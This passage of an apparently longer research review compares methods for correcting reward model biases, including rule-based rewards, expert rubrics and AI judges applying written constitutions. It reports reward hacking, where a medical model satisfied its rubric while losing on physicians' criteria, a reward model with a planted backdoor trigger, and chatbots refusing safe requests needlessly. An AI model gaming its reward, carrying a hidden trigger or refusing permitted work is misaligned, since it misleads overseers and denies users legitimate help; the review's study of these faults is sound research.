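| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller in all five |
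| Position of an answer in a list | Shifts of 2% to 28% | Smaller in three |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 24% to 63% of questions the model could otherwise answer | No reduction without a cost to useful agreement or other trade-offs |
| The style of particular language models | Weak correlations, averaging about 0.1 | Too entangled with content for a simple fix |

Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the first three corrections combined. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

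The results on length show that earlier remedies overcorrected in several models. The oldest model scored long answers higher, as raters often do. Developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove that preference, but several of these models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

The correction can also remove useful information. At full strength, a related correction for stated confidence raised one model's score for how well its preferences tracked correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, it left the second model's score about the same as with no correction.

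To apply the method to doses, a developer would write pairs of answers with and without a correct dose and remove the direction in the model that separates them. That might work if the model had learned a simple dislike of doses. But the same direction could also help it recognise a lethal dose, so removing it could do harm. Fein and colleagues had this problem with agreement, since a reward model should agree with users who are right. The developer would also have to know about the convention before writing the pairs.

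*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) deals with a different fault, in which a reward model reverses its preference when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The researchers took pairs of answers that four reward models had ranked correctly and tried to flip the ranking by paraphrasing both answers, or by attaching a warning to the better answer and a line calling the other "helpful and safe". One of the models had a planted backdoor, a trigger word that reversed its preferences.

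Two remedies used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the models' internal activations. The first suppressed the features that the altered texts activated unusually strongly. The second used all the features to learn a small correction to the score. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the correction restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of cases with added phrases, but in only 20% to 65% of cases with paraphrases. Suppression worked better against the backdoor on that data, restoring 95% of preferences compared with 21% for the correction, but it lowered one model's RewardBench 2 score from 83% to about 60%.

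This repair would probably leave a shared convention in place. If a reward model scores answers lower for giving doses, however they are worded, its preference is already stable under rewording. On the harmlessness data, the preference treated as correct is whatever the human raters chose. The learned correction restores their ranking after a rewording has disturbed it, so it could even make the model apply their convention more reliably.

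### Scores built from explicit rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards replace part of the rating work. Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, and some combinations of them, are the features φ in the total score:

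total score = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The researchers fitted the weights, w, so that the total would rank sample answers in the order the policy required. The reward model in this formula was trained only on people's judgments of helpfulness. The only human labels for safety were the researchers' own verdicts on 518 answers, which they used to refine the questions they asked the grading model.

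They compared the resulting chatbot with one trained only on helpfulness ratings and one whose training also included human safety ratings:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

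The rules reduced safety slightly and prevented most of the needless refusals. The safety raters had been labelling similar prompts for several months, long enough for conventions to form, but the comparison doesn't show whether a convention caused the refusals. The researchers had already corrected one shortage in those raters' data, but some imbalance may have remained.

Members of the research team judged the answers in the table without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They knew the policy extremely well, so the figures measure how closely each chatbot followed the policy as the team understood it. People who had never read the policy might have scored the refusals differently.

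Rules are much easier to inspect and change than raters' habits. If raters favour a US suicide hotline for users everywhere, the developer can add a rule that the number must suit the user's country, without anyone having to relabel old data. But the rules contain conventions too. For example, the ideal refusal under this policy includes a brief apology, which many outsiders might find unnecessary.

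The grading model also has to interpret words like "judgmental". Accuracy on the researchers' labels ranged from 44% for the smallest grading model to 94% for the largest, and chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. The helpfulness score still comes from raters, so it reflects any conventions they have about what counts as "helpful".

OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The company warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases, and it suggests combining rules with human feedback. It also acknowledges that rules work less well for subjective tasks, such as judging whether an essay is good.

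### Rubrics against expert preferences

Legal drafting is one such task. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote each piece under instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate, so the researchers knew the intended order. Each lawyer scored the pieces on some tasks with a rubric that other legal experts had written, and on the rest chose the better of two pieces.

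| Measure | Choosing between two | Scoring by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Comparisons that favoured the better piece | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

When two pieces of different quality levels were compared on a single criterion, they received the same rubric score about three-quarters of the time. The lawyers may have noticed strengths missing from the rubrics, but they may also have relied on length, because the better pieces were usually longer.

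To check this, Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 further pairs after reversing which piece was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the lawyers would have picked the better piece about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the rubrics' 54%. Length may also have affected the rubric scores, and in legal work a longer analysis is often better because it covers more exceptions.

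Experts' preferences therefore seem to reflect both their unwritten knowledge and their unwritten habits. A rubric leaves out whatever its writers didn't list, which can remove a convention but also much of the expertise. This experiment tested only evaluation, so it doesn't show which kind of judgment would train a better model.

Training on rubrics has had mixed results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model that learned to satisfy its rubric at the expense of what physicians wanted. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the model gained 5.5 points on coverage of the rubric and lost 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the gain was larger (17.7 points) and the loss smaller (8.2), so a developer who relied on that judge would have thought the training had gone much better.

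*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar conflict. In 304 of 432 comparisons, a judge given the rubric preferred the trained model's answer, while a judge without it preferred the original model's.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found gains from using a rubric derived from specialists' knowledge to train a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. The improvement held up on three measures that did not depend on the training judge, two of which used judges from different model families that never saw the rubric. The system is therefore unlikely to have just learned to score well with one judge, though different AI judges can interpret answers the same way. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than their human annotators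 agreed among themselves.

### AI judges and written constitutions

In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares two answers and chooses the one that better follows a written principle. These choices replace raters' choices at that step of training, but they still depend on how the model interprets the principle. "Minimize harm", for example, could cover only physical injury or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations.

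*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models differ in their readings of the same rules. The study adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and had five open models judge whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Because a single dissenter counted as a split, judges who each had an independent 13% chance of dissenting would split in about half of the conversations. For two rules, including one requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judges split in more than 85% of conversations.

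One of the five most disputed rules required "caution and conservative judgment". Judges could easily disagree about whether naming a correct dose breaks that rule. When a broad and a narrow reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended towards the broad one. An AI judge could therefore penalise answers for naming doses even if no rater had ever objected to doses.

Judges also disagree when they apply more detailed documents. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42. The researchers examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different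 interpretations of the principles, not to oversights. *SpecEval* (2025) likewise found that some models were consistently strict judges and others consistently lenient when they applied the same specifications.

More specific criteria reduce the differences between raters. When five AI judges applied detailed rubric criteria in *GIM* (2026), kappa averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.87 on quantitative reasoning to 0.68 on more subjective constraints. But judges can still differ in how strictly they apply an explicit item. In an example from *Judging the Judges* (2026), a rubric required an answer to respect a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, and the answer argued for overriding it. Some judges applied the item less strictly than others, so their ratings differed widely.

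He and colleagues tested two remedies borrowed from law. They told all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it for its purpose, and they had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until simulated readers agreed more. Both remedies made verdicts more consistent, although for some rules only a few methods of interpretation helped. As with the calibration of human raters, judges can still agree on a poor reading.

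Asking the public to write the rules is one way to bring in outsiders. In an earlier Anthropic project, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on principles for a chatbot. But the developers still decided how to filter and reword the statements, and He and colleagues consider many of the resulting principles too vague to apply consistently. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing separate principles. Reasons may help a judge with cases that no rule anticipated, but they need interpreting too. He and colleagues' results come from the older list of principles.

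A developer might try to settle these disputes by asking a language model for the ordinary meaning of "harmful". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises American judges who have consulted chatbots this way about disputed legal terms. The reply presents one contestable reading as a fact about usage and leaves out the rival readings. Asking a varied group of people who have never worked on the project would take longer, but it would show how many of them accept the dose.
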